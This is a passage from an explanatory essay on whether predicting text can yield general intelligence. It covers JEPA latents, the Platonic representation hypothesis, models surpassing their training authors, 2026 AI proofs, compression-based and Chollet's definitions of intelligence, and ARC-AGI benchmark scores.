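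The benefit of predicting latents may depend on the task. In *Predict and Reconstruct*, Boukhari (2026) trained two text encoders on Wikipedia, one to predict hidden tokens and one to predict both tokens and latents. The second encoder spread its latents more evenly and kept less information about exact words, but it did better on only one of four language tasks.

LLM-JEPA also requires the same content in two forms, which most text doesn't provide. In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero instead assume that the latents of a text trace a smooth path that is nearly straight over short distances, and they add a JEPA-style training term based on this assumption.

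### Whether text and image models converge

Vision models and language models seem to represent data more similarly as they get larger. Huh and colleagues observed this and proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This matters for link 3 because if a network trained only on text arranges descriptions of scenes the way a network trained only on pictures arranges the scenes themselves, the text network has learned something about the world from text alone.

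In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, a paper from AMI Labs and two universities. Suppose one JEPA trains on pairs of images and another on pairs of texts, and both sets of pairs connect the same states of the world. Then the two training problems are the same problem in different coordinates, and the resulting latents differ only by a rotation. The proof assumes that both networks reach the best possible solution, that this solution is unique up to rotation, and that each observation fully determines the state of the world. Captions don't meet the last condition, because they mention only part of a picture. The proof also doesn't cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, such as the one that controlled the robot arms.

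Balestriero and LeCun then show that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA. If h(c) is the latent of a context c, and w_y is the vector that the model stores for token y, the loss on the next token is

$$-\log P(y\mid c) = -\langle h(c), w_y\rangle + \log\sum_{v} e^{\langle h(c), w_v\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets measure how well two vectors line up and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term falls as the context's latent lines up with the vector of the token that came next. The second rises if the latent lines up with the vectors of other tokens as well, and this prevents collapse. If all tokens had the same vector, the model would give them equal probabilities and its loss would be no better than guessing.

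In this form, each training pair consists of a text so far and its next token. Both come from the same document, so they share the author's wording and style, and Balestriero and LeCun expect the network to spend part of its latents on these. Two people's captions of one photograph share only the scene. To compare the approaches, they trained the same small transformer on photo captions in several ways. They then measured what share of a picture's ten nearest neighbours, according to a separately trained image network, were also the nearest neighbours of its caption:

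| Training of the text network | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|
| Match different captions of one picture | 0.062 |
| Match two masked copies of one caption | 0.047 |
| Predict the next token | 0.042 |
| Predict the next token, with two captions of one picture in a row | 0.043 |
| Chance | 0.010 |

On a much larger collection of texts about web images, matching captions took 21.6 million samples to reach the score that next-token prediction reached with 900 million. The largest network trained this way had 109 million parameters and scored 0.184, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times its size, scored 0.154. These networks never predicted a token, and few of them collapsed. Dinh and Vo's failure therefore seems to come from guessing hidden words rather than from using latents for text.

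The comparison with Qwen favours the smaller network because that network trained on descriptions of images, many of them written by a model that had the images as input, while Qwen trained on text of every kind. A score of 0.184 means that fewer than two in ten neighbours agree, so the representations are still far from identical. The smaller network also can't write or answer questions.

The results for link 3 are mixed. Language models learn some of the structure of the visual world from text, and larger models learn more, as expected from the sufficiency argument, but they learn it inefficiently. However, an author's wording is a distraction only if the goal is to match pictures. For the sufficiency argument, it is useful evidence about the author.

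### Rolling latents forward

Some newer systems feed a latent back into the network as its next input, so they can reason without writing out every step. Hong distinguishes one-step error, where the network predicts a latent from the true previous one, from the error after several steps in which its only inputs are its own predictions. Suppose the latent is a single number that shrinks by a tenth at each step and then has random noise with variance 1 added to it. The best one-step forecast has an average squared error of 1. After eight steps the error is 4.3, and it eventually levels off at about 5.3. If the number doesn't shrink, the error after eight steps is 8 and keeps growing. LeCun's objection about compounding errors therefore applies to latents too, unless the system can check its predictions against new observations, as a robot can after each movement.

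A low token loss does not guarantee accurate latent predictions. Hong constructs a latent with two parts, one that determines the next token and one that drifts at random without affecting the output. The model predicts tokens perfectly, but its error in predicting the whole latent grows with every step. The drift is harmless in this example, but it would matter if a later step of reasoning used the drifting part, and the token loss would not reflect the drift.

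Developers of such systems therefore have to test the finished chain of reasoning. *StepJEPA* (November 2026) reports such a test for a method that predicts the latents of reasoning steps. Using this method, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 solved 45 per cent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It took between 59 and 79 milliseconds per problem, compared with 224 milliseconds for a model that wrote out its reasoning.

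## Whether a predictor of human text can surpass its authors

LeCun objects to what language models predict. Another objection is that a perfect predictor of human writing would write as people do, with the same mistakes and gaps in knowledge, so training on prediction should bring a model up to human level but no further. Patel raised this with Sutskever in their March 2023 interview.

The argument that better prediction leads to general intelligence could hold even if models could not surpass the people who wrote their training text, since a system that matched people at everything would already be generally intelligent. But many of its defenders expect lower loss to take models beyond human ability. Shlegeris and colleagues found that models already predict text better than people do. The dispute is about whether the same training can produce better chess, proofs or advice than the training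 text contains.

### A person who does not exist

Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even though such a person may never have lived. Patel asked where the model would get the insight, and Sutskever said from the data of regular people. He reasoned that a model that had learned why they behave as they do could change the characteristics of the person it was modelling and predict how someone far more able would behave. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree."

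But training a model to predict human text doesn't reward this extrapolation. When a web page introduces a genius, the next paragraph contains whatever its author imagined a genius would say. So if a perfect predictor took Sutskever's question for the start of an ordinary web page, it would produce an ordinary author's idea of brilliance. To answer as a real genius would, the model has to generalize beyond any text that training scored it on, which is link 4 again. Sutskever may be right that models can do this, but his reply assumes it.

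### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. His argument doesn't depend on extrapolation. His clearest example uses a hash, a short string of characters that a one-way function computes from a text. When a web page prints a hash followed by the text that produced it, the author can compute the hash from the text in a fraction of a second, but a predictor sees the hash first and has to reverse it to predict the text.

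If the hidden text is eight random lower-case letters, a model needs 37.6 bits to encode them unless it can reverse the hash, in which case it needs almost none. The loss therefore rewards an ability that the author of the page never had.

Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists didn't have to predict. If a chemist reads a melting point off an instrument, a model that assigns equal probability to a thousand values needs about 10 bits to encode it, while one that narrows it to ten values needs about 3.3. News reports likewise record events that perhaps nobody could have predicted. Other writers had more time than the model gets, since a person can spend an hour on the verses of a rap battle but the model has to predict each word in one pass through its layers.

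These examples show that predicting human text can reward more than human ability. Much of what people write down comes from instruments, computers and events, so a predictor of human text has to predict those as well as people. But the examples don't show that training can reach the abilities it rewards. There are about 209 billion strings of eight letters, for instance, and a network can't try them all in one pass. One commenter on the essay objects that nobody has given a reason to think that real architectures, with realistic amounts of data, can get close to perfect prediction.

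Another commenter disputes Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is harder than "being an actual human." On one view, human brains also learn by predicting their sensory input. Perfectly predicting everything a retina will register would also take superhuman intelligence, yet people don't have it. The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular learner will end up doing it. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the argument that a model trained to imitate human text can't get smarter than the text. His examples are enough to rebut that argument.

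### Many weak chess players

A model can also beat its sources by averaging out their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict records of human games from Lichess one character at a time. The first model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, and the limits for the other two were 1300 and 1500. None of the models was given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

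The result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as its predicted probabilities indicate. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. The team estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish:

- At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of roughly 1500. A gap of 450 points means that the stronger player would usually score about 93 per cent against the weaker one.
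- At a temperature of 1, the models did not surpass the players they had learned from.
- The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its sources at any temperature.

Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best source in their setting. Suppose k players contribute equally to the data in every position, and let R be the average score of a player's moves. A perfect predictor of the pooled data, f̂, plays each move as often as the players do on average, so

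$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

where f_i is player i. An average can't exceed the largest number in it.

Choosing the most probable move works more like a vote. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise each makes a different blunder. The predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. Sampling finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, but choosing the most probable move finds it every time. If all three players make the same blunder instead, it gets a probability of 0.6, and the predictor chooses it every time. The method therefore depends on the players making different mistakes.

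This may explain why the 1500 model failed. In common positions, the moves in its data were less varied than those in the weaker players' data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Players rated 1500 presumably lack the same understanding, so a vote among them can't supply it.

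Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Much of the benefit probably came from avoiding a few decisive blunders. The paper says that the experiment shows a model can remove errors, but gives no evidence that it can find solutions beyond a human expert. The experiment also doesn't test Sutskever's reply. Researchers could do that by labeling the games with ratings, training on players rated up to 1500 and then asking the model to play like someone rated 2000.

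### Combining what different people know

A model can also surpass its sources because authors specialise. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than other people do, as Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 10 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50 per cent. If each also writes 90 per cent of the text in their own field, a perfect predictor is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, in both fields. This works even at a temperature of 1, because the person who knows more about each field writes most of the text in it.

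Abreu and colleagues tested such effects with invented facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have learned before. In one experiment, 100 simulated authors each had the right answer to only 20 per cent of the questions and made independent errors. A GPT-2 model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent correctly at a temperature of 0, but stayed close to the authors' accuracy at a temperature of 1. In another experiment, each author knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. With enough authors who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

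The hardest experiment tested the model on questions that no author could answer. For example, one author might know where a person was born and another might know who is mayor of that town, but no author knows both. The researchers gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model all the single facts, along with 80,000 examples of combined facts that individual authors did know. It answered 34 per cent of the new questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a shortcut based on which names tend to occur together. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 per cent correctly.

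This modestly supports Sutskever, since the model went beyond what any author knew. But it did so by combining existing facts in a pattern it had been trained on 80,000 times, which is far easier than imagining how a wiser person would think. Writing out the intermediate step also split the question into two, each of which some author could answer. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

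### What a model can do and what it does

Predicting text perfectly requires a different level of ability from the one a model shows when someone samples a likely continuation. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors they will make. She makes those errors when she plays that person, even if she would not make them herself.

Suppose a model is predicting the text of a student's online homework, and the answer to 47 × 38 comes next. The student multiplies correctly 70 per cent of the time, which gives 1786, and otherwise forgets to carry, which gives 1736. A perfect predictor has to represent both the correct product and the student's habit, but an answer sampled from it is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Making its answers more accurate would raise its loss. Its average loss on this answer is 0.88 bits when it assigns the true probabilities,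 but would be 2.0 bits if it gave 1786 a probability of 0.99 and 1736 a probability of 0.01.

The objection therefore correctly describes a base model's default behaviour, which is to continue an average author's text in an average way. But the model can do better. If the page looked like an answer key instead of homework, the same model would assign almost all the probability to 1786. A low temperature would also help here, and post-training can make correct answers the default.

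A case from 2026 suggests that the gap between ability and default behaviour persists even in post-trained models. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function describing the primes all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. After more prompting, including messages like "believe in yourself", it made progress on a related problem, raising the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

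Anthropic suggests that Claude's initial doubts may have come from training text about how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, this would be a clear example of a model imitating human expectations and performing below its ability as a result. But the second attempt was also much larger, with about 60 copies of the model working for a day and a half, so the encouragement may have mattered less than the extra work.

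### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems found proofs that no human had written. In May, OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, and Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. In September a larger OpenAI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

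These results rule out a ceiling at human level for systems that start out as predictors of human text. They also seem to involve the kind of combination that Abreu and colleagues studied, on a far larger scale. The Erdős construction applies tools that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew to a question in geometry. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, mathematicians recognized very similar ideas in earlier work that the model had not credited. Claude's result on the zeros combined several recent papers with one from 2000. And when OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December, one of its two proofs followed a programme that its co-developer describes in Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*

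The results don't show that prediction alone let models surpass the people who wrote their training text, because the models also had tools and human help. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own and exchange messages. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved agents to it after a success on a related question, and passed useful findings between groups. The proof took about 88 hours, and another model spent 17 more translating it into Lean and checking it. People also helped with the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a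 crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Search can raise a system far above the level of its typical sample. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one correct proof is over 99 per cent, and a proof checker can pick it out. Reinforcement learning can then make such successes more common, because it rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble what a person would have written. In chess, AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by combining search with reinforcement learning, without training on human games.

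The Erdős result comes closest to showing what a model can do by itself, since OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or built it a system for searching through proof strategies. But it was a reasoning model, a type that developers usually train with reinforcement learning, and the announcement doesn't describe its training. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay wrote in a later review that such methods had made the question of what a pure text predictor could do "academic." That is largely true for anyone forecasting what AI systems will achieve, but the strong reading of the sufficiency argument still depends on the answer.

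Prediction was probably essential to these proofs. If the model's chance of writing a correct proof were one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail, and reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to reward. Pretraining on human mathematics makes promising attempts common enough for the other methods to work. To find out how much more prediction could contribute, researchers would have to give a base model the same tools and number of attempts, without reinforcement learning.

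## Intelligence as compression versus intelligence as efficient learning

Even if researchers ran that experiment, they might disagree about whether the result counted as general intelligence. If intelligence is the ability to compress, better prediction is greater intelligence by definition. If it is the ability to achieve goals, a predictor also needs a way to choose actions. If it is the ability to learn new skills from little experience, a model that needed trillions of words to reach a very low loss could still not be very intelligent.

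### Tests built on compression

In the late 1990s the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo used Kolmogorov complexity to build an intelligence test. The questions in his *Beyond the Turing Test* (2000) ask for the next letter in a sequence. He calculated each sequence's complexity with Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, is computable. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because two simpler sequences alternate. People made more mistakes as the complexity rose.

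A program can do well on IQ tests without being good at much else. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that scored around the human average on several of these tests. It was written to handle the usual types of question and little else.

Matt Mahoney chose a much broader test. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), he argued that a program which compressed text well enough could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer questions so that a judge can't tell it from a person. A model that knows the probability of every possible conversation can calculate

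$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question}) = \frac{P(\text{question followed by answer})}{P(\text{question})}$$

and choose its answers with these probabilities. If they match those of human conversation, no judge can do better than guess. The argument is sound for a perfect model, but it establishes only that the model would answer as people do, including their mistakes.

Gregory Chaitin's slogan is "Compression is comprehension", as quoted in *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!* (Bowery, 2023). He thinks of a scientific theory as a program that calculates the observations. If the program is as long as the list of observations, it explains nothing, and the shorter it is, the more it explains. This defines understanding without specifying what it enables someone to do.

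Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a contest in 2006. Entrants to the Hutter Prize compress a fixed extract from Wikipedia, which since 2020 has been a file of one billion bytes. The score is a two-part description length, the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that restores it. The program must run within about 50 hours, using less than 10 gigabytes of memory and a single processor core. A new record has to be at least 1 per cent smaller than the last, and each per cent is worth about €5,000. Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024 with a program called fx2-cmix. The best program of 2019 needed 116,673,681 bytes, so five years of work saved 5 per cent. (Entrants have since produced newer programs, including *cmix-obias*.)

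The record is 0.89 bits per byte, slightly below Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter for a human reader. The comparison favors the program because the file contains a lot of repetitive web markup. Despite this result, nobody uses fx2-cmix to answer questions. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether such programs learn syntax and meaning or just formatting, and suspects that the recent ones are overfitted to this one file.

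*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that the contest's rules exclude every large language model because they count the program's size. The rule prevents cheating, but it penalizes large models heavily. A model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves an extra 0.01 bits per byte of text must compress 800 terabytes to make up for the extra terabyte, and the contest provides only one gigabyte. The essay proposes scoring entrants on future edits to Wikipedia, which nobody can memorize, and limiting their computing power instead of their size.

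### Adding rewards to prediction

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there.

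An agent scores higher on this measure by doing well in more environments. If it earns 0.8 in each of two environments that take two and three bits to describe, and so have weights of 1/4 and 1/8, they add 0.8 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.3 to its score. A chess computer that earned nothing except at chess would score less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, since a description of chess takes more than a hundred bits. But these weights also make a few trivial environments account for most of the score, and anything as complicated as an office or a hospital adds almost nothing.

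The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had already described. It predicts as in Solomonoff induction, except that its programs read the agent's actions as well as printing observations and rewards. It then considers every plan and chooses the one with the highest expected reward under this mixture of programs, which is

$$V_\xi^{\pi}=\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi=\Upsilon(\pi)$$

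with ξ standing for the mixture. Maximizing the expected reward is therefore the same as maximizing the intelligence score. AIXI is optimal by construction, and as uncomputable as Solomonoff's predictor.

Compression provides AIXI's predictions but not its method of choosing actions. If a machine has two levers, one that pays out 90 per cent of the time and one that pays out 10 per cent of the time, an agent that knows these odds exactly but pulls the levers at random wins only half the time. It still needs to compare the levers and pick the better one. An agent that doesn't know the odds also has to try each lever to learn them, whereas a compressor doesn't choose the data it receives.

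Defenders of the sufficiency argument can reply that a text predictor doesn't need its own planning step where experts have recorded their decisions, because it can predict what an expert would do next and do that.

### How the choice of machine can ruin the measure

The lengths K(μ) depend on the choice of universal machine. For prediction, a bad choice adds a limited number of bits to the total loss, because the predictor sees each next symbol regardless of what it predicted and can correct itself. An agent's actions affect what it observes, so it may never see the evidence that would correct it.

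Suppose that doing nothing earns a total reward of 0.1 and pressing a button earns 1. On some machines, the shortest programs instead describe a trap, where doing nothing also earns 0.1 but pressing the button ends all rewards forever. If AIXI uses such a machine and starts with 95 per cent of its weight on the trap and the rest on the true description, it expects only 0.05 from pressing the button, so it does nothing. Both descriptions predict exactly what it then sees, so the weights never change and it never presses the button.

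Jan Leike and Hutter proved general results of this kind in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). On some machines, AIXI follows a fixed policy for as long as that policy keeps earning some reward, because it assigns high probability to such traps if it deviates. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum intelligence when another machine sets the weights. Any computable policy, even one that always presses the same button, scores close to the maximum under some machine's weights. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

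In practice people would choose an ordinary machine. Legg and Joel Veness tried this in 2011 with random programs in a very small programming language, and the scores ranked several learning algorithms roughly as expected. Choosing an ordinary machine makes the measure usable, but the ranking partly depends on someone's judgement about which environments are simple.

### Skill relative to experience

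François Chollet, then at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. A developer can buy skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Slightly simplified, his formula is

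$$I=\underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\omega_T\sum_C p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here T is a task, ω is the value of reaching a required level of skill at it, and C is a possible course of training, which occurs with probability p. The other quantities are fractions of the Kolmogorov complexity of S, the shortest program that reaches the required skill:

- Generalization difficulty, GD, is K(S | S_train)/K(S), where S_train is the shortest program that does best on the training examples. It is the part of the solution that the training examples leave open.
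- Prior knowledge, P, is the part of S that the system already contains before training.
- Experience, E, adds up the information about S that each training example gives the system and that the system did not have at that moment.

Two systems reach the same skill at a task whose solution needs 1,000 bits, and both start with 400 of them. The first sees a few examples, which leave 400 bits of the solution undetermined, and learns 600 bits from its training. It scores 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.4. The second practises on thousands of near copies of the test, which leave only 50 bits undetermined. It keeps forgetting what it has learned, so its training has to supply 1,600 bits. It scores 0.05/(0.4 + 1.6) = 0.025, a sixteenth of the first system's score, although both would get the same mark on an exam.

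A system with vast training data can therefore have high skill and low intelligence. Training data lowers the intelligence score only to the extent that it contains the solution to the task, so a trillion words irrelevant to the task add nothing to E. For a language model, nobody can calculate how much of the solution the data contained.

Chollet's definition uses the same theory as the compression view and has two of the same problems. It depends on the choice of machine, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. A short program can work out perfect chess from the rules by examining every possible game, so by this measure any system that knows the rules already contains nearly all of the solution, however badly it plays.

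The goal of compression is to find the shortest program for the training examples, but in Chollet's formula the difficulty lies in whatever that program leaves out. Solomonoff's predictor partly avoids this objection because it keeps every program that fits the examples, not just the shortest.

### Puzzles for testing efficient learning

To test his definition, Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept secret, according to *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver is then shown a new first grid and has to draw the second.

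In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair shows green lines on a black background. In the second grid, every black area that green cells completely enclose is yellow, while areas with a gap in the boundary stay black. Most people see the rule at once, using the ideas of an object, an inside and an outside, but no facts from school. Chollet limited the puzzles to such basic knowledge so that people and machines would start from similar priors, and gave each puzzle its own rule so that practice on one would help little with another.

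The puzzles also suit the compression view. A rule that explains all the pairs is a short description of them, and one can apply it to the new grid. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested how far this idea goes on its own. Their program, CompressARC, does no pretraining and never sees another puzzle. For each one it does the following:

1. Start with a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters, which produces a complete puzzle, including the missing grid, from random numbers.
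2. Estimate the total description length, meaning the information that fitting puts into the network and its inputs plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the known grids. The missing grid adds nothing, because there is nothing to compare it with.
3. Use gradient descent to reduce this total.
4. Read the answer off the missing grid.

If the shortest description of the known grids involves filling enclosed areas with yellow, the network will tend to fill them with yellow in the missing grid too. CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a yearly contest for ARC solvers, reports that it took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card.

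This is good evidence that compression can produce the kind of learning Chollet had in mind, since the program had almost no experience to draw on. It did have priors, because Liao and Gu designed the network to treat all colours alike, and all rotations and reflections of a puzzle alike, which suits these puzzles. It also failed to solve four in five puzzles, either because the right rule wasn't the shortest description for this network or because gradient descent didn't find it.

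Other small systems show how the score depends on what a solver starts with. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network at all. Their program AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the grids, guided by hand-written pattern matchers. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the public puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The contest entry that Frieder (2026) describes in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* runs a pretrained open language model with 176 billion parameters, whose agents write and test programs for each puzzle. (ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of the same kind from 2025.)

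| System | Source of its knowledge | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | design of the network | 20 | – |
| AlexNot | hand-written pattern matchers | – | 13.3 |
| Vakde's transformer | design, public puzzles | 44 | 7 |
| Frieder's agents | pretrained language model, further training | – | 87.2 |

The figures come from different test sets, so small differences mean little. The gap between the last row and the others is too large to come from the test sets alone, and pretraining probably accounts for much of it.

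### Scores up to the end of 2026

Large language models were bad at these puzzles for years. Chollet pointed out in December 2024 that OpenAI's models had gone only from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. Their prediction loss had fallen a great deal in that time. That month ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, announced a new record by o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation.

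Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. In 2025, o3 scored about 3 per cent and that year's contest winner scored 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, won in December 2026 with 91.25 per cent.

By then ARC Prize had moved on to games. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, puts the solver in a simple two-dimensional world without telling it the rules or the goal. The solver has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and it has to plan. People can solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent at first. Later results depended heavily on the test setup. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while in the adapted setup the software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long.

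| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December | 49.8 | 97.5 |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the surrounding software. But such software can make a weak model play well only if the model has already worked out something worth remembering. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it kept its earlier reasoning. Chollet's formula defines efficiency for a whole system, and a system that forgets has to learn the same thing twice. Both columns are therefore legitimate scores for two different systems.

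The number of actions is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. It also wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

### What each side can infer

Supporters of the compression view can point to that shorthand, because a few rules that predict how a game will respond are a compressed description of the game, and the model used them to win. Supporters can also cite CompressARC and AlexNot, which solve puzzles almost entirely by looking for short descriptions. But Case and Danger titled one of their sections "Compression Is Not All You Need", and half of what their program does is search.

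Supporters of Chollet's view can point out that better text prediction brought almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 from 2020 to 2024, and that scores jumped when developers added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length. This is fairly strong evidence against the strong reading of the sufficiency argument, at least for the losses that models had reached by 2024. It doesn't show that prediction was unnecessary, because nobody has reached such scores by applying the same reinforcement learning to a network without pretraining.

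The 2026 scores are evidence against the view that systems descended from text predictors can't learn an unfamiliar game. Marcus argued in 2023 that language models have no world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive and accepts that it builds symbolic world models. He still asks how robust this ability is, and he expects the system to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

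These scores don't settle how intelligent the systems are by Chollet's definition. A score measures skill, but his formula divides skill by prior knowledge and experience. OpenAI trained the version of o3 tested in 2024 on most of the public training puzzles, and developers can generate any number of similar ones. Each new game is unfamiliar in its details, but nobody outside the companies knows how many games of this type the models have practised on. For that reason, Vakde considers even ARC-AGI-1 unsolved by systems that learned from little data.

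People also bring experience to an ARC-AGI-3 game. Adults have played other games, and evolution has given them a concept of objects. Comparing how many moves people and models take is therefore a fair measure of how quickly each learns a game given what they already know, but it can't show which needed less experience to reach that ability.

### Charging for slow learning

Prequential coding offers a way to combine the two views. The total code length grows with the prior knowledge written into the training program and with the amount of experience the model needs before its losses fall. Chollet put both quantities in the denominator of his measure of intelligence.

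Two learners that predict yes-or-no answers can have the same final loss but learn at different speeds. For example, both might lose 1 bit per answer until they find the rule and 0.1 bits per answer afterwards, but one finds it after 10 answers and the other after 1,000. Over 2,000 answers, the fast learner needs 209 bits and the slow one 1,100, so their prequential lengths differ clearly. Over a million answers, they need about 100,000 and 100,900 bits, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

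How much the measure rewards fast learning thus depends on the length of the stream. In pretraining, the stream is so long that slow learning adds little to the total, about 2 per cent for Chinchilla. On ARC, where every puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, slow learning accounts for almost all of the total. A compression test that Chollet could accept would use thousands of short, unrelated tasks instead of one long text.

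A recent compressor shows how prior knowledge counts toward the size of a compressed file. *tufazip* (Tommy He, 2026) compressed the Hutter Prize's file to 105,388,353 bytes, 5 per cent below the prize record, for a benchmark of Mahoney's that allows more computing power. Its transformer has 163 million parameters, which would take up about 326 megabytes at two bytes each. But the compressed file includes only a pretrained starting point of 4.33 megabytes, because prequential coding lets the decoder learn the rest from the text it has already decoded. Including the starting point makes the file smaller only if it improves the early predictions enough to save more than 4.33 megabytes.

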